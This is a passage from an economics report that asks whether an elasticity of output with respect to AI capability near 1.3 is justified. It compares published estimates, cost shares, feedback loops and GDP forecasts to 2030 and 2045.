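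Testing whether the marginal value of intelligence is accelerating takes a much larger trial than testing whether better models help. If the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 0.5 across workers and θ is 0.3, researchers need about 90 workers per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between two models, one with twice the time horizon of the other. If a third model doubles the horizon again and θ rises to 0.4 over that second doubling, detecting the rise with the same probability takes about 2,450 workers per model.

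Errors in measuring capability make the elasticity harder to calibrate. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138 ECI points, a gap that corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. If the true gap between two models is half the measured gap, an analyst who trusts the measurement will report half the true θ.

### Narrow ability, broad ability and a moving target

An index also combines abilities that may differ in economic value. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. Two models with the same score could therefore be worth very different amounts to a software company, and a firm that switched between them would gain or lose output with no change in C.

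The distinction Cunningham and colleagues draw between narrow and broad capability shows how benchmarks that measure only narrow skills bias estimates of θ over time. Suppose that narrow capability, such as skill at coding and mathematics, quadruples while broad capability rises by 20 per cent, and that output is proportional to broad capability. An analyst using only narrow benchmarks will estimate θ at 0.13. If developers then find a way to improve broad capability as fast as narrow, the estimate will jump to 1, although the economy responds to broad capability as before.

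Developers can also train models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks, which Epoch AI acknowledges would inflate some scores. Scores would then rise faster than useful ability, and the estimate of θ would be too low.

Even a perfect estimate of θ may not last, because θ can change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues think research is probably becoming more responsive to capability, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* (Narayanan and Pace, 2025) models customers who choose between goods made by people and goods made by AI, and the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing power.

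As AI goods get cheaper, their share of spending shrinks until σ reaches 1 and grows afterwards. It would take σ about 20 years to reach 1 under the rough values that Narayanan and Pace suggest. If θ moves with AI's share of spending, as the cost-share identity implies, it could fall for years and then rise. Researchers could not predict the rise from data collected during the decline. The timing is very uncertain, because Narayanan and Pace offer those values only as a starting point and expect them to vary between uses.

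### The data that economists have asked for

Cunningham and colleagues list the measurements that would help most. They want AI laboratories to break down their research spending into staff, experiments and inference, which would supply the missing cost shares. They also want estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024, because most developers no longer publish it.

They also ask for a randomised trial of the benefit from *extra* capability. Existing surveys compare work with AI to work without it. Anthropic's engineers, for instance, reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues get their figure of 9 per cent per ECI point by spreading that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think fourfold is probably too high. If the true gain were twofold, the figure would be about 4 per cent.

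A laboratory could measure how far researchers and compute can replace each other by randomly varying how much of each its teams get, but this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected little from either change alone but much from both together, their answers would imply that the two inputs are strong complements.

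To calibrate the elasticity for GDP, Cunningham and colleagues want records that link the tasks people use AI for to the output of their firms or industries, and that track both as models improve. AI companies have much of the usage data, while employers and statistical agencies have the output data, so they would have to share information about individual firms to build these records.

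## Is an elasticity near 1.3 justified?

Until such records exist, anyone who needs a value of θ for the whole economy has to assume one, and 1.3 is an assumption. There appears to be no published estimate or derivation of 1.3 for the response of output to capability. The number appears in work on AI and growth, but it describes something different each time. We can still use published figures on how AI work responds to capability and on how much AI costs to work out what would have to be true for 1.3 to be right.

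### Where the number turns up

The most likely source of confusion is Zhang and Zhang's exponent of 1.3. It applies to the production of capability, so the effect on output still depends on θ. If θ were 0.05, a 2.46-fold gain in capability would raise output by about 5 per cent.

*Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth*, a growth model on the preprint site Research Square, has a term of the form 1 + β. In it, AI's research effort is proportional to M · T^β, where M is the stock of AI capital and T is accumulated compute. If M and T grow at the same rate, research effort grows 1 + β times as fast. A value of 1.3 would therefore need a β of 0.3, but the model's baseline is 0.08. The paper estimates β by regressing the logarithm of models' benchmark scores on the logarithm of their training compute:

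| Models | Score used | β | 1 + β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 models, 2020–2025 | Average | 0.064 | 1.06 |
| 131 models, 2020–2025 | Best | 0.095 | 1.10 |
| 56 leading models, 2024–2025 | Average | 0.159 | 1.16 |
| 56 leading models, 2024–2025 | Best | 0.182 | 1.18 |

None of these comes near 0.3. In the model, growth becomes explosive once AI supplies 93 per cent of research effort with the baseline β, but a β of 0.3 would lower that threshold to 77 per cent.

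The regression is also a poor guide to the usefulness of AI. *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* calculates that doubling the performance of leading models would take 78 times as much compute. But the leading models already averaged 0.67 out of a maximum of 1, so no amount of compute could double their scores.

The paper does use 0.3 once, in a proof that firms invest too little in AI research. There, the efficiency of AI capital rises with the amount of AI capital to the power 0.3. Research effort is efficiency times the amount of AI capital, so it rises with an exponent of 1.3. The paper calls the 0.3 "standard" but cites no source. In the calibrated version of the model, efficiency instead rises in proportion to AI capital up to a critical mass and then stops depending on it, so the exponent is 2 before that point and 1 after it. The proof's arithmetic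 is also unreliable, since it calculates one term as 6.0 but enters it in the total as 0.60.

Kurniady (2025), in *Total Output of the Future*, lets the exponent rise with scale. Output depends on (S · D)^q, where S is the stock of AI systems that learn from use and D is the data available to them. The exponent q equals a + b · ln(S · D), so the output elasticity of S is a + 2b · ln(S · D). With any positive b, this elasticity eventually passes 1.3 if S · D keeps growing. If a is 0.5 and S · D starts at 1, that takes about 3,000-fold growth in S · D when b is 0.05, but only about 55-fold growth when b is 0.1. Kurniady has no data for choosing between such values.

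### Similar numbers that measure something else

Tadepalli's tail index of 1.31 describes how quickly the human share of AI research shrinks as time horizons lengthen. The return to software research, usually written r, is a more tempting substitute for θ. It is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson (2025) used r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to examine whether AI research could speed itself up. If r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency, so progress can accelerate without extra chips.

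Tadepalli divides the growth of software efficiency, 0.92 log points a year, by the growth of research staff, 0.86, to get an r of 1.07. His comparison with other studies gives these figures:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Language models, by Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, one study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, by Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
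| Language models, by Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The two values nearest to 1.3 come from computer vision, and both ranges extend well below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that their measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. We could infer nothing about GDP even from an exact r, because r relates research effort to software efficiency. A country could have an r of 1.3 and a θ close to zero if firms had little use for the better software.

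θ is also easy to confuse with an elasticity of substitution. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so 1.3 would be high for that pair. For AI capital and labour, *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* assumes an elasticity of substitution of 2.

The value of σ helps determine whether AI raises wages. In the paper's more general version, AI raises wages only if a second elasticity, between ordinary capital and the combination of AI and labour, exceeds σ times capital's income share of one third. With a σ of 2, the second elasticity must exceed 0.67, which is near the top of the usual range for capital and labour. With a σ of 1.3, it must exceed only 0.43. The response of output, θ, depends on AI's current share of income, so it is the same for a σ of 1.3 and a σ of 2 if AI's share is the same.

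Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used changes in relative prices to estimate how easily a third pair of inputs, researchers and the compute they use for experiments, can replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Published estimates for this pair run from no substitution at all to easy substitution, a range that includes 1.3 but is too wide to single it out.

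Imas and colleagues also have a condition that involves an exponent above 1. They call AI "supercooperative" when output per worker in an all-AI firm keeps rising as the firm grows. With an exponent of 1.3, doubling the number of AI workers would raise output per worker by 23 per cent. The exponent here measures the gain from adding workers of fixed quality, and Imas and colleagues do not estimate whether any AI system meets the condition.

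### How AI work responds to training compute

There is one quantity for which 1.3 is a reasonable value. It is the response of effective AI labour, N = I · C^γ, to training compute. With C as e^ECI, Cunningham and colleagues put γ at 0.15 to 0.3 and the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute at about 6.5. They don't multiply the two figures, but the chain rule allows it. If inference compute stays fixed, the elasticity of N with respect to training compute is 6.5 · γ:

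| γ, with C = e^ECI | Elasticity of AI labour with respect to training compute | Effect of ten times the training compute on AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.98 | × 9 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | × 20 |
| 0.3 | 1.95 | × 89 |

An elasticity of 1.3 corresponds to a γ of 0.2, which is inside the published range. This is less independent support than it seems, because Cunningham and colleagues obtained γ by dividing the training–inference exponent c by 6.5. Multiplying γ by 6.5 recovers c, which was already between 1 and 2. Any error in the 6.5 cancels out if both steps use the same figure.

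The 6.5 comes from a regression of ECI scores on the natural logarithm of training compute. That relationship has been close to linear over many orders of magnitude, so Cunningham and colleagues treat the elasticity as constant. They also apply it to better algorithms, which is less certain. Research they cite found that pretraining algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If better algorithms depend on scale in this way, they can't fully replace extra compute.

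Whether 1.3 is a good value for c depends on the direction of the trade, because Villalobos and Atkinson's rules of thumb imply a c of only 0.5 to 1 for a developer that adds training compute.

Prices provide a rough outside check on c. Tadepalli uses an estimate that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond falls 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better chips. Training compute for leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. If that growth caused the whole fall in inference compute, c would be about 0.7 to 0.8. If a threefold annual gain from algorithms also counts as extra training compute, c is about 0.45. The 3.2-fold estimate comes from a small set of openly available models. Their training compute may have grown more slowly than that of the leading models, in which case c would be higher.

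The Research Square model's β plays the same role as c, since M · T^β has the same form as I · T^c. But β is between 0.06 and 0.18, while Epoch AI puts c at around 1. The two figures measure different things. In the regression, doubling training compute raises the average score of leading models by about 12 per cent, while a c of 1 means that doubling it halves the inference compute needed for the same work. A model that scores 12 per cent higher may be worth far more than 12 per cent more copies of the old one.

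Doubling both training and inference compute multiplies AI work by 2^(1+c), so the elasticity of AI work with respect to total compute is 1+c. An elasticity of 1.3 would need a c of 0.3, which is lower than any of the direct estimates. For total compute, 1.3 would therefore be a cautious value, at least over the range in which developers can trade training for inference.

### What 1.3 would require for GDP

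To get from AI labour to GDP, we need AI's share of costs, s. With s held fixed, θ = s · γ, so a θ of 1.3 requires a γ of about 2.2 if s is 60 per cent and 65 if s is 2 per cent. These shares are rough bounds. Sixty per cent is close to human labour's current share of American businesses' costs. Two per cent is AI investment's share of GDP in the Research Square model, and it may be too high because the paper's measure includes software and data as well as computing.

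Whether a γ of 2.2 is plausible depends on the unit of capability. Cunningham and colleagues' range can be converted to the other two measures with the conversions used earlier, by which a tenfold increase in training compute is worth about 15 ECI points and a doubling of the time horizon about 5:

| Measure of capability | γ | θ if AI's cost share is 2% | θ if AI's cost share is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
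| e^ECI | 0.15–0.3 | 0.003–0.006 | 0.09–0.18 |
| Training compute | 0.98–1.95 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.59–1.17 |
| Time horizon | 1.1–2.2 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.65–1.3 |

On the time-horizon scale, θ only just reaches 1.3 if γ is at the top of its range and firms spend as much on AI as they now spend on people. If C is e^ECI, θ stays below 1.3 at any cost share, because γ itself is below 1.3. With today's cost share, θ is less than a thirtieth of 1.3 on every scale.

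### What could loosen the bound

The calculation holds s fixed, so it leaves out one of the main ways that better AI raises output, which is by taking over more tasks. In the simple case where output is a Cobb–Douglas product of equally important tasks and we ignore ordinary capital, this effect adds a term to θ. The term is the rise in AI's share of tasks per unit of ln C, multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the work AI does on each of its tasks to the work people do on each of theirs.

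Suppose AI does 20 per cent of tasks and γ is 1.44 on the time-horizon scale, which is the same as 0.2 when C is e^ECI. Each doubling of the time horizon then gives AI another 10 per cent of all tasks:

| AI work per automated task, relative to human work per human task | θ, with C as the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.29 |
| 10 times | 0.62 |
| 100 times | 0.95 |
| 1,100 times | 1.30 |

If AI is only as productive as the people it replaces, automation adds nothing at first. It adds a lot if AI is already far more productive than people when it takes over a task, which might happen if law or custom had kept people in the job. Wider automation can therefore multiply θ several times, but reaching 1.3 this way requires an extreme productivity gap.

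Automation has a stronger effect when the economy reinvests the gains. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, automating 8 per cent of tasks doubles long-run growth and automating 13 per cent makes it explosive. But θ is defined with other inputs held fixed, so it excludes the effect of reinvestment. With AI doing 13 per cent of tasks and γ at the top of the time-horizon range, s · γ is only 0.28. Explosive growth in such a model does not require θ to be above 1, so it is not evidence that θ is that high.

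Increasing returns loosen the bound in a different way, by raising each elasticity above its input's cost share. If doubling all inputs multiplied output by 2^1.2, a cost share of 60 per cent would need a γ of 1.8 instead of 2.2. But this is far from enough in today's economy, where the share is 2 per cent. With a γ of 2.2 on the time-horizon scale, returns to scale would have to be about 30, so that doubling every input multiplied output by about a billion.

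AI research gives a rough idea of how far the cost-share formula could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9 per cent more research productivity per ECI point implies an elasticity of 0.09 with C as e^ECI. Inference would have to make up 29 to 58 per cent of laboratories' research costs for s · γ to equal that, with γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues think its share is probably still low compared with those of staff and experiments.

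If engineers overstated their gains, and the true gain since early 2025 was twofold instead of fourfold, the required share falls to between 14 and 29 per cent. If the actual share is 10 per cent, the reported gains exceed the formula's prediction by a factor of between 1.4 and 6. A gap like this would arise if firms were still learning what AI is worth to them, or if AI were automating new tasks. Even if a factor of 6 applied to the whole economy, the highest estimate of θ for a 2 per cent cost share would rise only to about 0.26.

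### Could θ be above 1 anywhere?

The strongest case for an elasticity near 1.3 is a product that AI makes almost alone. If inference makes up 90 per cent of a service's costs and γ is 1.44 on the time-horizon scale, θ is 1.3 for that service. An automated service that finds and fixes software bugs might come close. θ might also exceed 1 briefly for a firm that reorganises its work around a more capable model.

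These are elasticities of physical output, and the value of that output rises more slowly because extra supply lowers the price. On OpenRouter, the higher estimates of the price elasticity of demand are about 1.1. At that elasticity, a 1.3 per cent rise in a service's output raises its revenue by only about 0.12 per cent. A developer that read a θ of 1.3 as a forecast of its revenue would overestimate the increase by a factor of about 11, although its customers would benefit from the lower prices.

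For GDP, the main objection is bottlenecks, which are central to Jones and Tonetti's account. The forecasts of explosive growth at 13 per cent automation rule out bottlenecks by assuming that σ between tasks is 1. World Commerce Review acknowledges that with bottlenecks, a large stock of AI workers would lower the elasticity of output with respect to those workers.

The decline can be fast. Suppose the economy reaches the most favourable case, with AI at 60 per cent of costs, γ at 2.2 on the time-horizon scale and θ at 1.3, but σ between tasks is 0.5. A rise of about 38 per cent in the time horizon then doubles AI labour, which reduces AI's cost share to 43 per cent and θ to 0.93. At recent rates of progress, that rise would take less than two months.

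Automation could prevent the decline by giving AI new tasks as fast as its existing ones get cheaper. Keeping AI's cost share at 60 per cent would require each doubling of the time horizon to automate about 68 per cent of the work that people still do, if each new task used as much inference compute as each old one. For AI research, Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling automates 60 per cent of the remaining work, within a range of 30 to 73 per cent. Most other work involves physical tasks that a longer time horizon does not automate, so the figure for the whole economy would probably be below 68 per cent.

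## How much do growth forecasts depend on the elasticity?

The definition of θ holds every other input fixed, but a growing economy spends part of its extra output on more inputs, including chips to train and run AI. Growth forecasts have to include that spending, and they can then change a great deal depending on whether an elasticity is slightly above or slightly below 1.

### Reinvesting the gains

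Suppose that capability is proportional to compute T, that output is proportional to T^θ, and that the economy always spends the same fraction of its output on new chips. With suitable units, compute then follows:

dT/dt = 0.2 · T^θ

Compute starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 20 per cent a year, whatever θ is. Dividing both sides by T shows that the growth rate is 0.2 · T^(θ−1). As T rises, this rate falls if θ is below 1, stays constant if θ is 1, and rises if θ is above 1. For any θ other than 1, the solution is T = [1 + 0.2 · (1−θ) · t]^(1/(1−θ)), where t is the number of years:

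| Years | θ = 0.7 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 15 | 8.5 | 20 | 2,154 |
| 16.7 | 10 | 28 | infinite |

When θ is 1.3, the bracket is 1 − 0.06t, which reaches zero after 16.7 years. Because the exponent is negative, T becomes infinite at that point. No economy can do this, so at least one of the assumptions must fail earlier. The three paths are close together for the first five years, so a short run of data would not show which one an economy was on.

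The dividing line is at 1 only because the example measures capability by compute. Under the earlier conversions, it is about 1.1 if C is the time horizon and 0.15 if C is e^ECI. If θ were 1.3 on the e^ECI scale, compute would become infinite after eight months.

The example also assumes that chips never get cheaper and never wear out. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, sets both the annual fall in chip prices and the annual loss of chips to wear and obsolescence at 15 per cent. Adding each of these to the example separately gives:

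| Change to the example | T after 16.7 years, θ = 0.7 | T after 16.7 years, θ = 1 | θ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 28 | infinite after 16.7 years |
| Chips get 15% cheaper every year | 430 | 31 million | infinite after 8.1 years |
| 15% of chips are lost every year | 1.7 | 2.3 | infinite after 31 years |

Compute grows more with a θ of 0.7 and falling prices than with a θ of 1 and constant prices. But prices can't fall for ever, and Sytsma assumes they stop falling at 1 per cent of the 2025 price.

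Bottlenecks prevent the explosion if they push θ below 1 early enough. Suppose θ is 1.3 until compute has risen tenfold and 0.7 from then on. After 16.7 years, compute is only about 100 times its starting level, and its growth rate is falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

If chips come into use a fixed time after the economy pays for them, compute is finite at every date, because each year's new chips are paid for out of an earlier year's output. The growth rate still rises without limit when θ is 1.3. The delays are long enough to matter for forecasts that stop at 2030. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres.

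### When several loops run at once

Better AI raises output and speeds up AI research, and these two feedback loops reinforce each other. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give a condition for growth to accelerate with any number of loops. For every pair of inputs that accumulate, they calculate the percentage by which additions to one rise when the stock of the other rises by 1 per cent. These percentages form a matrix, and growth accelerates if its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than 1.

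Cunningham and colleagues apply this to AI and find that the condition reduces to a sum. If we leave out data and replace two of their elasticities with cost shares, the sum has three terms:

| Loop | Strength |
|---|---|
| Better AI speeds up AI research | r · u · q |
| Extra output pays for more training compute | θ · q |
| Extra output pays for more compute for research | r · s · θ · q |

Here r is the return to software research, u is the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, q is the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute, and s is the share of research budgets spent on compute. AI progress becomes self-sustaining, accelerating without any outside increase in inputs, if the terms add up to more than 1. The reinvestment example includes only the θ · q loop, with q equal to 1.

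Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the research loop, because they expect the loops that run through the economy to be slower. They set r to 1 because algorithms have improved, and research inputs have grown, about threefold a year. With q at 6.5, the loop is strong enough if u is above 0.15, that is, if each extra ECI point raises AI research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent a point, which puts the strength of the loop at about 0.59.

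The threshold moves a long way with r, which depends on two uncertain growth rates. Estimates of algorithmic progress run from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, and laboratories' growing use of inference may have pushed growth in research effort above threefold:

| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Annual growth in research effort | Gain per ECI point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
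| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

At the top estimate of algorithmic progress, a gain of 9 per cent a point would be enough to make AI progress self-sustaining, so the calibration only weakly supports the conclusion that it is not yet so. Forecasters have also given acceleration a modest probability. In an exercise that METR ran in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) gave 8 per cent.

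With the economic loops included, we can calculate how large θ would have to be to supply the missing 0.41. About a third of the cost of developing a model has gone to researchers' pay, so we can set s at two thirds. The two loops that contain θ then have a combined strength of 10.8 · θ, so θ for GDP would have to be about 0.04 when C is e^ECI, or 0.28 when C is the time horizon. Today's AI cost share implies values at most a sixth as large. The economy's response to capability is therefore still too weak to make up the shortfall, but a θ far below 1.3 would be enough.

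The loops are much stronger if Y is the revenue of an AI company instead of GDP. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. If capability caused all of that growth, θ for revenue would be 0.08 with C defined as e^ECI, and the three loops would add up to about 1.4. The total would be 1 if capability caused roughly half of the growth. If the true research gain since early 2025 was twofold instead of fourfold, capability would need to have caused about 85 per cent of the growth for the total to reach 1. Much of the growth came from new customers and wider use, so the total could be on either side of 1. Investors also supply most of the money that AI companies spend, so a change in investors' expectations could strengthen or break the loop before revenue changes.

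### What forecasters assume about 2030

None of the main forecasts of GDP has a parameter equal to θ. The forecasts differ enormously all the same:

| Forecast | Growth with AI | Growth without AI | How the forecasters chose the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.10 to 0.16 points a year higher for a decade | – | One calibration |
| Anthropic Institute, modest | 2.4% in 2030 | 2.0% | Evidence for 2026, assumptions for 2030 |
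| Anthropic Institute, substantial | 5.4% in 2030 | 2.0% | Evidence for 2026, assumptions for 2030 |
| Anthropic Institute, extreme | 15.4% in 2030 | 2.0% | Evidence for 2026, assumptions for 2030 |
| RAND, Tool World | 2.0% a year to 2045 | 1.8% | 1,000 random draws from wide ranges |
| RAND, Agent World | 5.8% a year to 2045 | 1.8% | 1,000 random draws from wide ranges |

The figure for Daron Acemoglu is the one Sytsma cites. The three scenarios come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Korinek and colleagues place Acemoglu's estimate just below their modest scenario. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that none can yet be ruled out.

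Their model is task-based, with σ set at 0.5. AI can affect some share of the tasks that people do, firms actually use it for a share of those, and each use raises productivity by some amount. The product of the three numbers largely determines the gain in GDP:

| Value in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Extreme ÷ modest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% | 2.5 |
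| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% | 3 |
| Productivity gain per task, in logs | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 2.7 |
| Product | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 | 20 |
| GDP above its path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% | 20 |

GDP gains 20 times as much in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, and the product of reach, adoption and gain per task is also 20 times as large. On a logarithmic scale, reach and adoption account for two thirds of that difference, and the gain per task accounts for the other third.

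Some evidence supports the 2026 starting values. The share of tasks within AI's reach, 14 per cent, comes from records of what people use Claude for at work, and the adoption share, 10 per cent, comes from a government survey of American firms. The gains per task reflect trials and reports from leading firms. All the values for 2030 are assumptions, although Korinek and colleagues keep the share of tasks within the range that other researchers have rated as feasible for AI.

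If capability keeps rising at its recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the time horizon will double nearly ten times between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Dividing the logarithm of each scenario's GDP gain by the logarithm of the rise in the time horizon gives elasticities of at most 0.002, 0.012 and 0.04. These overstate θ, because firms in the scenarios also adopt more AI and install more capital. With a θ of 1.3, the same rise in the time horizon would multiply GDP nearly 7,000-fold by 2030. To use 1.3 for GDP, a forecaster would therefore have to measure capability on a very different scale or expect AI progress to almost stop.

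Korinek and colleagues also varied how easily the economy can add capital. Limits on adding capital act like the adjustment costs missing from the reinvestment example. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 21 per cent above its path without AI if a 1 per cent rise in the return to capital increases the supply of capital by only 1 per cent, and 43 per cent above it if capital is available without limit at a constant return. This twofold range is wide but far smaller than the gap between the scenarios.

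The forecasts include almost no feedback from AI through research. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, because physical work limits research. Korinek and colleagues set the path of gains per task in advance, so that path has to include any speed-up from AI improving itself. They say their estimate of the effect on innovation is probably a lower bound.

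### What people expect

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults for their views in August 2026 and fed the answers into the model. The median respondent's answers imply that GDP will be 8.6 per cent above its path without AI by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The implied gain is less than 3 per cent for a quarter of respondents and more than 19 per cent for another quarter.

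The public disagrees most about the productivity gain per task. The upper quartile of survey answers is 11 times the lower quartile for this gain, compared with about three times for both AI's reach and its adoption. About 30 per cent of people expect AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 per cent expect it to cut the time at least in half. Few respondents can have seen careful measurements of the gain, so the survey is not evidence of its true size.

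The executives Barrero and colleagues surveyed were more cautious. They expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over three years, which is closest to the modest scenario. Executives know their own firms well, but most had not yet seen any effect from AI, so they were probably extrapolating from very little evidence.

### How much σ matters depends on the horizon

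Because σ is 0.5 in all three scenarios, it explains none of the difference between them. That could be an accident of the design, so it is worth changing σ and leaving everything else alone. Korinek and colleagues give a formula for the gain in total factor productivity. If AI performs 30 per cent of people's tasks, as in the extreme scenario, the formula gives these gains:

| σ between tasks | AI raises productivity on its tasks 2.2-fold | 10-fold | Without limit |
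|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 25% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 30% | 49% |
| 0.75 | 14% | 39% | 121% |
| 1 | 16% | 51% | unlimited |

The 2.2-fold column uses the extreme scenario's assumption for 2030. Raising σ from 0.3 to 1 increases the gain only from 12 to 16 per cent, compared with a gain of 0.7 per cent in the modest scenario. Bottlenecks have little effect when AI is only a couple of times better than people at the tasks it does, but they become decisive when it is ten or a hundred times better, which is why Jones and Tonetti's long-run results depend so heavily on σ.

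Until 2030, then, the pace of automation explains most of the disagreement. GATE also supports this, since much of what it predicts depends on the FLOP gap between today's AI and full automation. It has no single GDP forecast because its users choose the settings, but Korinek and colleagues group it with the models that produce growth similar to their extreme scenario.

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, AI closes a FLOP gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude in about three years and a gap of 7 in about six. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead, these times fall to about two and four years. Halving the gap therefore halves the time, while more than tripling the pace of algorithmic progress shortens it by only about a third. Researchers can roughly track the growth of compute and algorithms, but nobody can measure the gap until AI has closed it.

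### Forecasts to 2045

Twenty years leaves more time for reinvestment. In Sytsma's Agent World, AI agents can replace people in any job, and in Tool World they can only assist. Output in Agent World is:

Y = K^α · [A · (L + ω · N)]^(1−α)

Here N is the number of AI agents, ω is how many people's work each agent does, and A is the stock of ideas. With α at 0.35, the elasticity of output with respect to the number of agents can't exceed 0.65. Growth can still accelerate because output is reinvested in both capital and agents. Once agents do most of the work, doubling capital and agents together doubles output, which is the θ = 1 case of the reinvestment example. Any growth in A then makes output growth accelerate.

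Sytsma drew 1,000 random combinations of parameters. In Agent World, GDP in 2045 averaged 3.7 times its level without AI, compared with 1.03 times in Tool World. A few extreme runs pulled up the Agent World averages, so its mean growth rate was 5.8 per cent a year while the median was 4.6. In about 2 per cent of runs, Agent World ended up poorer than Tool World because agents were inefficient and compute was scarce.

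Sytsma then trained a statistical model to predict the difference in growth between the two worlds from the parameters. The best predictor was the number of full-time AI workers that one unit of compute can support, followed by the share of GDP spent on new computing hardware. Sytsma varies the first parameter by a factor of 1,000, from 0.00001 to 0.01, and classes it as highly speculative, with no direct evidence. It depends on both the compute needed to run a model and how good the model is, so it includes much of what C^γ represents.

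Ranges this wide fairly reflect how little is known, but the averages depend on where the ranges begin and end. The range for ω, for example, starts at 1, which leaves out agents less productive than people. Agent World also has perfect substitution between agents and people, free movement of workers and no physical bottlenecks. Sytsma presents it as an upper bound, and the 5.8 per cent is better read that way than as a central forecast.

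Sytsma's later report examines whether one bloc of countries could use AI to pull permanently ahead of another. It models the gap between the two blocs and does not forecast GDP for either. Its most important parameter, λ, is positive if a lead in technology helps a bloc improve its AI faster, and negative if the follower catches up through imitation and the spread of knowledge.

About one in five of the 4,000 runs converged, with the initial lead fading away. In roughly half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. λ was positive in 96 per cent of those runs. In the other 4 per cent, the leader reached that ratio mainly by spending its extra income on more hardware.

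The headline frequencies depend heavily on the range for λ, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50. Every value was equally likely, so λ was positive in about five runs out of eight. About 78 per cent of those runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the runs with a negative λ. The top of the range comes from Eth and Davidson's estimate that automating AI research would speed up software progress three- to sixfold. Sytsma took a fourfold speed-up and assumed that half of software progress matters for AI quality and that a quarter of the extra speed becomes a lasting lead. If the lasting share were a tenth, the top of the range would be about 0.2.

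Over 20 years, therefore, the spread in forecasts depends more on the sign of the feedback than on the size of any single elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues ask nearly the same question about the sign when they compare 9 per cent with 15 per cent, except that λ also allows for imitation by rivals. On their figures the research loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration, which corresponds to a negative λ, but that could change if the gain per ECI point keeps rising.
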